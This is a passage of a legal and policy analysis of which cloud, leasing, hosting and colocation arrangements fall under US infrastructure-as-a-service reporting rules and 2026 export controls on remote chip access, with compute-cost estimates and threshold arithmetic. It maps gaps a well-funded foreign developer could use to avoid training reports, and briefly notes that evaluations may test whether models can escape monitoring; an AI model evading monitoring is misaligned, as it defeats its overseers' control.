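A joint venture works the same way if it is a separate company. Suppose a French laboratory and an American GPU cloud each own half of a Delaware company, which buys a cluster and rents it to the laboratory. The Delaware company is a US IaaS provider and the laboratory is its foreign customer. Half ownership might give the laboratory a strong say in how the cluster runs, but the arrangement can still be IaaS because the definition describes a consumer's lack of hardware control only as typical.

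The answer could change if there were no joint company. Two developers might buy a cluster together, each owning half of every machine and using it half the time. Each would be running software on its own property, so it is hard to see what either would be offering the other. If one partner ran the cluster for both, that partner would resemble a hired operator. Commerce would probably look closely at a partner that paid very little of the cost and used most of the computing.

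### Ownership, possession or operation

Who operates the hardware is a better test of who provides IaaS than who owns or possesses it, though no single fact settles all these cases. If the owner of the chips were always the provider, a refinancing could create an IaaS provider, and cloud companies that lease their hardware would not count. SpaceX leases chips from investors and sells computing to customers, and it would make little sense for its duties to Anthropic's successors to depend on which racks had an outside owner.

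A test based on possession would cover colocation hosts, which house other people's machines but don't run them. A test based on operation would correctly cover the GPU cloud and exclude the landlord and the passive lessor. Its weakness is that it would also cover a hired operator that runs hardware supplied by the customer.

A better test treats the provider as the company that makes running machines available and continues to control who can use them. SpaceX meets this test because it can give Anthropic's capacity to someone else after 90 days. A chip lessor doesn't, because it can normally take the chips back only if the lessee defaults or the lease ends. Commerce has not adopted this interpretation, but it fits the preamble's emphasis on access to hardware and places the duty to identify customers on the company that gives them access.

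Ownership still matters for the separate requirement that the product be owned by a US person or operated within the United States. Morales reports that SpaceX's lenders worry that they could not reclaim chips that end up in orbit. A cluster in orbit would not be operated within the United States, so its status would depend on who owns it. SpaceX would own the cloud service but perhaps not the chips, and the definition does not specify which of the two a US person must own.

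### What the provider of a dedicated cluster can know

A company that rents out bare-metal servers usually can't read the customer's code, data or model weights, but it knows how many accelerators it has supplied, of what type, and how they are connected. It can use this information to estimate the largest training run the customer could complete. The total operations equal the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed the software achieves, and the time in seconds.

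For example, an Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If the customer's software achieves 40 percent of that, 16,000 chips perform about 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second and would reach 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's AI order, in about six months. The provider can calculate this when it signs the contract.

The provider can't tell from the size of the order whether the customer will train one large model, train several small ones or serve an existing model to the public. Power readings help somewhat, because thousands of chips often speed up and pause together in a large training run, while the load from public use tends to follow the time of day. But many developers now train models partly by having them generate and test large numbers of answers, which can look like public use. A provider that also runs the scheduler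 has better evidence because it can see job sizes and run times.

Before building a cluster with fast links between all its chips, a provider normally asks what the customer wants it for. The provider almost certainly meets the knowledge standard if the customer is a foreign AI company that has announced a new model, but probably doesn't if the customer is a foreign bank ordering 500 accelerators.

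Many contracts limit how far a provider can inspect a customer's work, often with good reason, to protect privacy and trade secrets. Such a clause would not by itself amount to willful avoidance. It would look worse if the provider had stopped collecting data it used to collect, or had told its sales staff not to ask about training. The provider would still know the size of the cluster.

The provider would also have to judge whether the model could help with malicious cyber activity, even though it couldn't test a model it had never seen. However, the proposed list of relevant abilities includes social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) and finding software vulnerabilities, and any frontier language model now has some ability at both. In practice, the Secretary's technical conditions would mostly determine which models were covered, and Commerce never issued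 them.

Long contracts make it unclear when a provider must report. The report is due after a "transaction", but a customer with a three-year cluster may train a dozen models without signing anything new. Commerce's example of a transaction that becomes reportable partway through suggests that the provider must report when it learns of a relevant change. It is less clear whether the provider must file again for every later model. A report filed at signing would identify the customer and the hardware, but the provider could only guess at the dates and sizes of most of the training runs.

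A passive chip lessor would know less about the work done on its chips. According to Morales, the lease to SpaceX may lack a written guarantee that the chips will stay on Earth, and a lessor that can't be sure of that is unlikely to know which model the chips are training. But it does know that it has leased tens of billions of dollars of accelerators to a company that trains frontier models. Lessors, like landlords of the largest campuses, would often know enough to report if the duty applied to them.

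### Which arrangements count

The percentages in this table are rough estimates of the chance that Commerce and the courts would find that a supplier in the arrangement sells the developer an IaaS product. They do not cover whether the supplier is a US person or whether the customer is foreign.

| Arrangement | Status | Chance | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare-metal cluster, of any size and for any term | Clearly in | 98% | The provider supplies and maintains the machines |
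| Dedicated cluster with a scheduler that the provider runs | Clearly in | 90% | The customer runs its own training code |
| Cluster rented from a joint-venture company that the customer partly owns | Clearly in | 90% | The venture is a separate entity |
| Leased chips that a hired operator runs | Uncertain | 50% | Whether the two contracts form one product |
| Chip lease in which the chips return to the lessor | Uncertain | 40% | Whether supplying hardware is enough without running it |
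| Developer-owned chips that an outside company runs | Uncertain | 25–50% | Whether the developer can take back control |
| Chip lease with a nominal purchase price at the end | Uncertain, probably out | 20% | The lessor mainly provides credit |
| Sale and leaseback in which the developer keeps running the chips | Probably out | 10% | The developer gains cash, not computing |
| Customer's own chips in a bare colocation cage | Clearly out | 5% | The customer supplies the processing |
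| Lease of a bare building | Clearly out | 3% | The landlord supplies no computing resource |
| Developer's own chips in its own building | Clearly out | Under 1% | Nobody offers the developer computing |

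## How easily frontier training could fall outside the definition

A company that houses someone else's chips is very unlikely to count as an IaaS provider. It seems to follow that a developer could train a frontier model in the United States without any company having to report it. The argument runs:

1. A developer can obtain its own accelerators.
2. A host can house them without supplying any computing.
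3. A host that supplies no computing is not an IaaS provider.
4. So no company has to file a training report.

TeraWulf and other landlords already lease out buildings for clusters much larger than a single training run needs, and the definition almost certainly doesn't cover these landlords. It is less certain that a developer can readily buy and run its own chips, or that no other company in the arrangement would have to report.

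### What a run of 10^26 operations costs

A training run of 10^26 operations, the figure mentioned in Biden's AI order, is a convenient test case. With the same assumptions about the H100 as before (10^15 operations per second at 40 percent utilization), it would take 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. About 32,000 chips would finish it in 90 days. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power draw at about 1,450 watts per H100, including its share of the other computing equipment, so the cluster would need about 47 megawatts before cooling.

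Newer chips would make the cluster much smaller. Nvidia began selling its Blackwell chips around the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI's figures, a Blackwell GB200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s and draws about 2,090 watts. At the same 40 percent, the run would need 12,700 GB200s and 27 megawatts. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, might need only half as many chips.

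The best public guide to purchase prices is a Malaysian cluster that the cloud company Aolani plans to run for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Tom's Hardware reports a value of around $2.5 billion for 500 racks of GB200s. At 72 chips per rack, that is about $69,000 per chip, including its share of the rack. The policy researcher Lennart Heim put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast.

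| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 32,000 | 12,700 |
| Power for the computing equipment | 47 MW | 27 MW |
| Price to buy the chips | $960 million | $880 million |
| Price to rent them for 90 days at August 2025 rates | $90 million | $91 million |

The rents in the table come from a market survey, quoted by Epoch AI, that found prices of $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200 on three-year contracts. Heim's estimates for a run of this size were similar, at more than $100 million for the computing, or probably a billion to buy the hardware.

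For a single 90-day run, buying costs about ten times as much as renting. But the buyer keeps the chips afterward, and a provider would probably charge more than the three-year rate for such a short rental. At $3.30 an hour, the rent on a GB200 reaches its purchase price after about 2.4 years. The buyer also has to pay for a building, electricity and staff.

Rents may have risen sharply since that survey. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI presumes are Blackwell chips. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour. At that rate, the run would cost around $315 million, and rent would match the purchase price in a little over eight months. One contract doesn't establish a market price, and chip prices may have risen too. Still, a developer that expects to train continuously for several years has a good financial reason to own its chips, whatever the law requires.

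Avoiding a training report is a much weaker reason to leave the cloud. The provider would do the paperwork, and a developer with nothing to hide would lose little if the government learned the size and dates of its run, so the proposed rule would have driven few ordinary developers out. A developer with state funding and a strong wish for secrecy might have paid the extra cost of leaving.

### Models trained with less computing

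A threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high to cover most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that the company had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for shared limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the lower figures to rapid progress in algorithms and considers training computation an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

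If Commerce had set the threshold missing from its 2024 proposal at 10^26 operations, a foreign developer could have openly rented machines from an American cloud company and trained a model with as much computing as Anthropic used for most of its 2026 releases, and the company would not have had to report it. Whether hosts count as IaaS providers would have made no difference, because even a provider that the rule clearly covered would not have had to report the training.

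A lower threshold would cover more of these runs, but smaller runs are also cheaper to do outside the cloud. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 1,270 GB200s for 90 days. They would fill 18 racks, cost roughly $88 million and draw less than 3 megawatts. Many colocation sites could supply that much power, but they would also need liquid cooling for the racks. A run ten times as large would need about $880 million of hardware, which far fewer companies could afford, and 27 megawatts, which far fewer hosts could spare.

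Kaplan's disclosure worried some supporters of oversight based on computing power. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more. Nesov's example was Claude Fable 5.0. If it took 3 × 10^26 operations and this year's better methods cut the requirement about threefold, a developer using those methods would still need about 10^26 to match it. Both numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how a fixed threshold can catch the first model at a given level and miss later ones that are just as capable.

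Anthropic would rather base limits on tests of finished models, including whether they can escape monitoring, with outside evaluators who have access to the developer's internal processes. This approach might work for a developer's own safety policy, but it would be of little use to an IaaS provider, which never sees the model and can measure only things like the number of chips and the length of the rental.

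### Time and dependence on other companies

Companies that buy their own chips also need time to get them running, though perhaps less than one would expect. The GPU cloud CoreWeave used to need about three months to get delivered hardware working for customers, but had cut this to weeks by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some companies waited much longer in 2025, when many early GB200 systems sat idle for months because their racks overheated.

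Leasing the building can be a bigger problem. The example's 27 megawatts is only about half the capacity of SB Energy's hall in Austin, and would cost around $90 million a year at that hall's rent. But the Austin lease runs for 15 years, and a landlord with many tenants waiting has no reason to accept one that wants to leave after a single training run. A developer would have to commit to the space for years, which again favors developers that train continuously.

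A developer that rents chips can quickly stop depending on them, as xAI did. In 2024 it trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. By September of that year it had 100,000 chips running at its own Colossus site near Memphis, and Epoch AI estimates that it had doubled that number by the following February. It may still have kept the Oracle cluster. Even the richest owners seem to rent when they cannot build fast enough. Meta, which owns around a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, signed large cloud deals in 2025 with Google, CoreWeave and others.

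A developer that owns its chips still depends on a chip maker and a landlord, and often on lenders. All of them would learn something about the project, since no one would sell 12,700 accelerators or lease 27 megawatts without knowing the customer. The proposed rule would not require any of them to report what they learned to the government.

### How much frontier capacity developers own or rent

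Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The table combines those estimates with the accompanying documentation on who owns the chips. The table gives capacity in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of H100 chips that would have the same total speed.

| Developer | Capacity, end of 2025 | Who owned the chips |
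|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Virtually all cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Virtually all cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta for about 0.9 million, cloud companies for the rest |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | Its own group for about nine tenths, mostly cloud companies for the rest |

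On these figures, developers rented about half of the capacity from outside companies, and their own corporate groups owned the other half. The split is approximate. Google DeepMind's figure alone could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other businesses.

Almost none of the chips in the total were both owned by an independent laboratory and kept in someone else's building. Google and Meta may keep some of their chips in leased halls, but Epoch AI's figures do not separate these from chips in buildings the companies own. Ownership is also less clear-cut than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes chips to companies informally and notes that outside investors or data-center developers share ownership of some xAI sites.

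These figures cover training and all other uses, including answering users' questions. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 capacity for research and training, and most laboratories probably use more of their research and training capacity for experiments than for final training runs. Capacity is therefore a poor guide to where the largest runs take place. A run of 10^26 operations has nonetheless become small relative to total capacity, since 32,000 H100s are about half a percent of what the five developers had.

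Anthropic leases the buildings and the chips separately at its five Fluidstack sites, which will have about 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI estimated Anthropic's entire capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts. Only the first of Anthropic's directly leased data centers was reported as operating in 2026, so this arrangement probably still accounts for less than 5 percent of the five developers' capacity. It could account for a large share by 2028 if the planned campuses open.

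Renting is also growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that went to SpaceX to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had used for its own models until May. The same machines became part of an IaaS product when SpaceX started renting them out.

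Most companies outside the five laboratories have to rent computing if they want large amounts of it. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A developer can obtain its own chips, but so far this has mostly meant a very large company buying them for its own laboratory.

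### Campuses that developers own themselves

A developer that owns its campus doesn't need a host. Meta's largest disclosed training run of 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, almost exactly the number in the example above. Meta had already built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models. Because Meta trained on its own machines, nobody was offering it an IaaS product.

The answer is less clear when the owner and the developer are different companies in one group. A division cannot be its parent's customer because it has no separate legal existence, but a subsidiary can be if the two companies have a formal business relationship. A parent that only allocates chips to a subsidiary laboratory in an annual budget may have no such relationship. However, large groups often sign written service agreements between their companies, partly because tax authorities want to see what the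 companies charge each other.

Google DeepMind is the most interesting case because its headquarters are in London. If a British subsidiary trained a model on machines that an American Google company owned and ran, the definition, read literally, would make the subsidiary a foreign customer of an American provider. Google could answer that "offered to a consumer" implies some sort of market, and that a company does not offer its subsidiary a product by giving the subsidiary's researchers a login. The chance that Commerce would require a report is perhaps 50% if the two companies had a written agreement, and lower if they did not.

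Commerce would have little reason to argue that supply within a corporate group counts as an offer in Google's case, because the government can question Google directly about its models. It would have more reason if the parent were foreign. A Chinese or French group could set up an American subsidiary to own a campus and let engineers in its home country train on it. If supply within a group never counted as an offer, that group could use a large American cluster without needing a host or identifying anyone.

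### Why the gap matters mainly for foreign developers

All five developers in the table below belong to American companies, so their own training would not trigger a report under any arrangement, except possibly when a foreign subsidiary does the work. The table separates the rule's limit to foreign persons from the limit set by the definition of an IaaS product.

| How the developer gets its computing | American developer | Foreign developer |
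|---|---|---|
| Rents machines from a US IaaS provider | No identity verification or training report | Identity verification, and a report if the model qualifies |
| Puts its own chips in a host's building | Neither | Neither from the host |
| Uses its own campus | Neither | Neither, unless one group company supplies another |

Among developers, treating hosts as IaaS providers would affect only foreign ones, because the rule is limited to foreigners. The government would not learn about OpenAI's training in Ohio or Anthropic's in Kentucky this way. A critic who thinks the government should know about every frontier training run is therefore objecting mainly to that limit, not to the hosting gap.

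The case for closing the gap therefore depends on how many foreign developers train in American facilities on their own chips. ByteDance is the best-documented foreign user. The Information's *China’s Nvidia Loophole* reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, and that American export rules did not then stop Chinese companies from buying or renting such chips for use inside the United States. Engadget's *TikTok’s AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips* adds that the US-based servers contained H100s and were for training AI models. By January 2025, ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds, according to chip analyst Dylan Patel on ChinaTalk.

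Oracle was selling ByteDance an IaaS product, so the deal did not rely on the hosting gap. Under the proposed rule, Oracle would have had to verify ByteDance's identity and report any training of a model that met the conditions. The rule would also have covered the similar deal that China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, sought with other cloud companies.

The Information also reported that the Chinese cloud companies Alibaba and Tencent had discussed getting Nvidia chips for data centers they would operate themselves in the United States. If either company had bought chips, put them in a leased American building and trained its own models there, the landlord would have had no duty to report the training. If the company had instead rented out the chips through an American subsidiary, that subsidiary would have been an IaaS provider.

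The discussions show that at least two foreign companies with enough money considered operating their own chips in the United States, but not that either did. There is no public case of a foreign developer training a frontier model on its own chips in an American host's building. The SoftBank affiliate in Austin could become one, depending on how it uses the hall.

A foreign developer can also avoid the rule by renting from a non-American company abroad. Under ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani, for example, Aolani will own and operate the machines in Malaysia, so no US person would be the provider. The November 2026 export rule aims to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). But developers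 from countries that those restrictions do not target can still rent abroad, which for most of them would be simpler than buying chips and shipping them to Texas. In 2021, some commenters warned the Department of Commerce that restrictions on American providers would send foreign customers to companies headquartered elsewhere.

### Whether anyone else would have to report

If a foreign developer leases its chips or hires an outside operator, the lessor or operator may be an IaaS provider even though the landlord isn't. To be confident that no supplier had to report, the developer would need to buy the chips outright and run them with its own staff.

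A foreign company that builds a cluster in the United States will usually set up an American subsidiary to hire staff, sign the lease and own the equipment. If the subsidiary runs the machines and engineers at the parent's offices train models on them, the subsidiary, which is a US person, is supplying working computers to another company. The odds are roughly even that this makes it an IaaS provider with a duty to report its own parent.

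The parent could instead leave the training to the subsidiary and receive only the finished model. The subsidiary would then be supplying a model rather than computing resources, so under the regulation's text it would probably not be an IaaS provider. However, in its worked example of training in a third company's building, Commerce assigns the report to the American company that does the training. Commerce might therefore expect the subsidiary to report, although the regulation places that duty only on IaaS providers.

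So for a foreign developer, it is much less certain that no company has to report than that the host doesn't have to. But a report from the developer's own subsidiary is worth less than one from a cloud provider such as Oracle. A cloud provider has its own records of the chips it supplied, faces its own penalties, and gains nothing by hiding a customer's work. A subsidiary takes orders from the company it is reporting on, so a developer that wanted secrecy could tell it not to file.

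### The rule's original target

Defenders of the definition can reply that it was aimed at attackers who move between cheap rented servers, not at tenants of large data centers. Colocation would suit such attackers poorly, because they would have to buy a machine, get it to the site, and leave it behind for investigators when they moved on. A definition that covers rented servers and leaves out buildings is sensible for this purpose.

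The reply works well for customer identification but less well for the training reports, because a model trained on purchased chips is just as useful to an attacker as one trained on rented chips. Even for those reports, Commerce's notice describes clusters to which providers and resellers "provide access as a service". The drafters seem to have assumed that anyone training a large model would rent chips, which fairly described most developers without a very rich parent company in January 2024.

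It still fairly describes nearly every foreign developer known to have trained models in the United States. The worrying exception is a well-funded developer, perhaps backed by a state, that can spend $900 million on chips and wait a few months for them to be installed. Its landlord and chip supplier would know its name, and its electricity use would be hard to miss, but the government would not get the details of the run that a training report contains.

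## Export and reporting rules that cover chips, clusters or facilities

A foreign developer could train a model on its own chips in a leased American building, and the landlord would have nothing to report under the US definition of infrastructure as a service because it sells no computing. Other rules don't depend on whether anyone sells a cloud service. Export controls apply to the chips themselves, an American proposal and a California bill from 2024 based their requirements on the size of a cluster, and a European law explicitly covers data-center services.

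### Why renting chips was outside export control

American export controls apply to goods, software and technical information. A company needed a license to ship an accelerator to a restricted buyer, but for years it did not need one to let the same buyer use the accelerator over the internet. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

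BIS likewise didn't consider a program exported when a foreigner ran it on an American server, as long as the user couldn't download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

That approach works reasonably well for software, because someone who only uses a program learns little about how to copy it. It works badly for accelerators, because a developer wants them for the computing they do and can get that computing from chips in another country. Under the opinions, ByteDance could rent chips that Nvidia could not ship to it in China.

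### The November 2026 export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company now needs a license to export advanced chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it knows they are going to a data center that will give "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power to any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The data center itself can be in another country, such as Norway, although Johnson describes the data centers as being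 in the D:5 countries.

The rule leaves the cloud service unregulated but attaches a condition to the chips, so it narrows the effect of the advisory opinions without fully reversing them. It covers complete servers as well as chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the condition still applies after a foreign manufacturer builds the chips into its own product, however small the American share of the product's value. BIS also kept an older rule that extends its authority to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Without that rule, a chip could go from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia without coming under American law.

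"Knowledge" has the same meaning as in Commerce's proposed training reports, so a seller can't safely ignore obvious signs of a Chinese end user. Chip exporters and data centers must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. BIS will decide license applications case by case.

The headquarters test handles subsidiaries much better than the 2024 customer-identification proposal because it applies regardless of where a subsidiary is incorporated. But the export rule, section 744.24, covers far fewer nationalities. It does not restrict a French laboratory's access to chips, although the laboratory would be a foreign customer under the 2024 proposal.

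The use of chips can also change after they arrive. A Singapore company might buy accelerators for local banks and later rent them to a Chinese AI developer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" would then need a license. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale.

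Data centers that were already providing this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The government probably chose that consequence because many of these data centers received their chips lawfully and may have made no new transfer that could require a license. The government can still threaten their supply of new chips, which matters to any operator that replaces its hardware every few years. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable".

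Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This exemption could be hard to enforce. ByteDance, for example, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and could use the same accelerators to train language models. To detect this, a provider of bare-metal servers would have to rely on the contract, the customer's word and indirect signs such as power use.

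The rule also requires a license for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the government thinks buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on to others. American-headquartered companies are exempt if there are regular reports on the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption depends on who receives or uses the chips, not on who owns the building. An American cloud company could put its own chips in a Malaysian landlord's hall without this license, but the landlord would need one to import the same chips for itself.

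In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. A Chinese company could therefore apply to have H200s shipped to Shanghai, and a foreign cloud company could apply to buy H200s and rent them to the Chinese company.

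### How many chips reach the threshold

A "significant volume" of computing power means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold.

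That many H100s would fit in 95 servers, draw about 1.1 megawatts before cooling and cost roughly $23 million at $30,000 each. GB200s are about 2.5 times as fast, so about 300 of them, or a little over four racks, would reach the threshold. Aolani's planned Malaysian cluster for ByteDance would be about 120 times the threshold.

The threshold applies to the access that companies from the listed countries receive. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that it is low enough to cover almost any AI data center, which is right about the size of the facilities. But a data center with 50,000 accelerators could rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company without a license if it had no other customers from the listed countries. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the machines that serve these customers separate. Otherwise an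 operator might have to count a whole shared pool, even if its Chinese customers normally use only a small part of it.

TPP measures computing speed, not the total amount of computing, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year and stay below the threshold. At 40 percent utilization, it would get about 9 × 10^24 operations, more than 300 times what it would get from 758 H100s in a day. But 758 H100s would need over ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so the threshold is low enough to stop a developer from training the very largest models while staying just below it.

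BIS also accounts for customers that might divide a cluster between buildings by adding together the capacity of "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls with 500 H100s each would exceed the threshold if they worked as one system. Having the same landlord wouldn't be enough to link them. That would depend on the tenant's network and software, and the landlord might not know how either works.

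### Landlords and the license requirement

BIS uses "data center" to mean both facilities and companies. The data centers it describes as linked are facilities, but those that must investigate their customers and obtain licenses can only be companies. The distinction hardly matters when a cloud provider owns its building, but in a leased building at least two companies could be the "data center" with those duties.

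If a GPU cloud keeps 5,000 H100s in a leased hall in Malaysia and starts renting them to a Chinese developer, it has changed the chips' use and needs a license. The landlord has not supplied the chips and does not control access to them.

The landlord's main risk is that "owner", read alone, could easily mean the owner of the building. But the phrase ends with "or other party making the transfer", which implies that owners and operators need a license only when they make a transfer themselves. A landlord that never holds the chips can't transfer them or decide who uses them. There is perhaps a 15 percent chance that BIS would require a license from the landlord in this example. The chance is about the same for a turnkey hall and a build-to-suit campus, because supplying the cooling or following a tenant's design gives the landlord no more control over the chips.

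A colocation host is a little more exposed to export rules because its staff may handle the servers. Plugging in a cable on a customer's instructions shouldn't matter, but a host that imports accelerators for a customer takes part in the shipment and would have to find out who will use them. Some hosts offer this import service to foreign customers that have no local company.

Even a host that needs no license can break export law. General Prohibition Ten, a long-standing export rule, forbids anyone to store, use, finance or service a controlled item knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. If a host learned that its tenant was renting chips to a Chinese company without the required license, it could violate this prohibition by continuing to house the chips. The rule doesn't require hosts to file anything, but it gives them good reason to ask who a tenant's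 customers are and to include a right to terminate in the lease.

Malaysia has gone further in naming the services that hosts provide, advising data-center operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to seven companies that the United States had added to a trade blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms* reports that the seven include the Singapore company Megaspeed and two Malaysian firms, MSFusion and Speedmatrix. The advice concerns particular tenants and does not help identify unknown ones. But it clearly applies to colocation and building leases, whether or not either counts as a cloud service.

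### Facilities inside the United States

Section 744.24 almost certainly doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because it requires a license only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. A reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country. Moving accelerators from a warehouse in California to a data center in Texas is none of these. BIS also describes the rule's purpose in terms of "overseas" and "foreign" data centers, although it refers to data centers "wherever located" too, and Stan describes the rule as covering any data center, anywhere.

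Oracle could therefore rent accelerators in Virginia to ByteDance without a license under this section. A Chinese company's American subsidiary could also buy accelerators domestically and run them in a leased building in Texas. The 2024 proposal would place no duty on the Texas landlord either, so the rules on chips and the proposed rules on services have the same gap.

The Remote Access Security Act could close much of this gap. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let Commerce control remote access to an item as well as its physical export. Remote access means using a controlled item over a network from another location. Because that definition doesn't require the item to leave the United States, Commerce could write rules for a Chinese company's use of accelerators in Texas.

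The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024. It passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, but the bill doesn't appear to have become law. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes remote access as outside the export rules until November 2026 and attributes the change to the new rule.

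The bill would let Commerce require licenses for remote access to chips, but it would leave most of the details to later rules, including who would need the license. That is easy to decide for a cloud service, because the provider grants the access. But if a Chinese company owns chips in Texas and its engineers log in from Beijing, no supplier has granted them access. Commerce could require a license from the subsidiary that runs the machines, but it would be harder to justify requiring one from the landlord.

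### Commerce's 2024 proposal on large clusters

In September 2024, eight months after the customer-identification proposal, BIS proposed that companies report their own large training runs and computing clusters. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national defense. A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

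- training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations
- "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second, connected by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second

BIS would then have sent the company questions on topics such as its security measures, who held the model's weights, and safety test results. The duty applied to US persons whether or not they sold anything to foreigners. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic would all have had to report their own work, which the customer-identification proposal does not cover.

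Reaching the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 100,000 H100s at 10^15 operations per second each, about 130 times as many as under the export rule. BIS didn't specify the bit length, and counting 8-bit operations would halve the number of chips. A cluster at the threshold could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month at 40 percent utilization. A developer willing to wait three months could use a cluster a third of the size and stay below the threshold, but it would still have had to report the run.

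"Coming into possession" is the phrase most likely to cover a host. A colocation host is only weakly comparable to a warehouse, which in one legal sense possesses the furniture it stores, because the colocation customer keeps its servers in a locked cage and decides who touches them. A wholesale tenant possesses the whole hall and everything in it. The chance that a host would have had to report a tenant's cluster is perhaps 10 percent for colocation and below 5 percent for a building lease. It would be higher for a build-to-suit company that also installed and connected the computers, since that company might be "developing" a cluster.

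"Acquiring" could have covered finance companies that buy accelerators and lease them out, whose position under the IaaS definition is uncertain. Taking title to the hardware might have been enough to be covered, though a lessor could argue that it bought only chips and that the lessee assembled them into a cluster.

This proposal would have covered the case that the customer-identification proposal handles worst. If a French laboratory set up a Delaware subsidiary and trained a model with 10^26 operations on its own chips in Texas, the subsidiary would have had to tell the government, regardless of the landlord's status. But the information would have come from the developer, with no separate report from a supplier to check it against.

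The proposal implemented the same Biden order as the training reports, which Trump has since revoked, and BIS has not issued a final version.

### Cluster operators in California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have put duties on both AI developers and the companies whose clusters they use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His veto message mainly criticized the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models and didn't discuss the cluster provisions.

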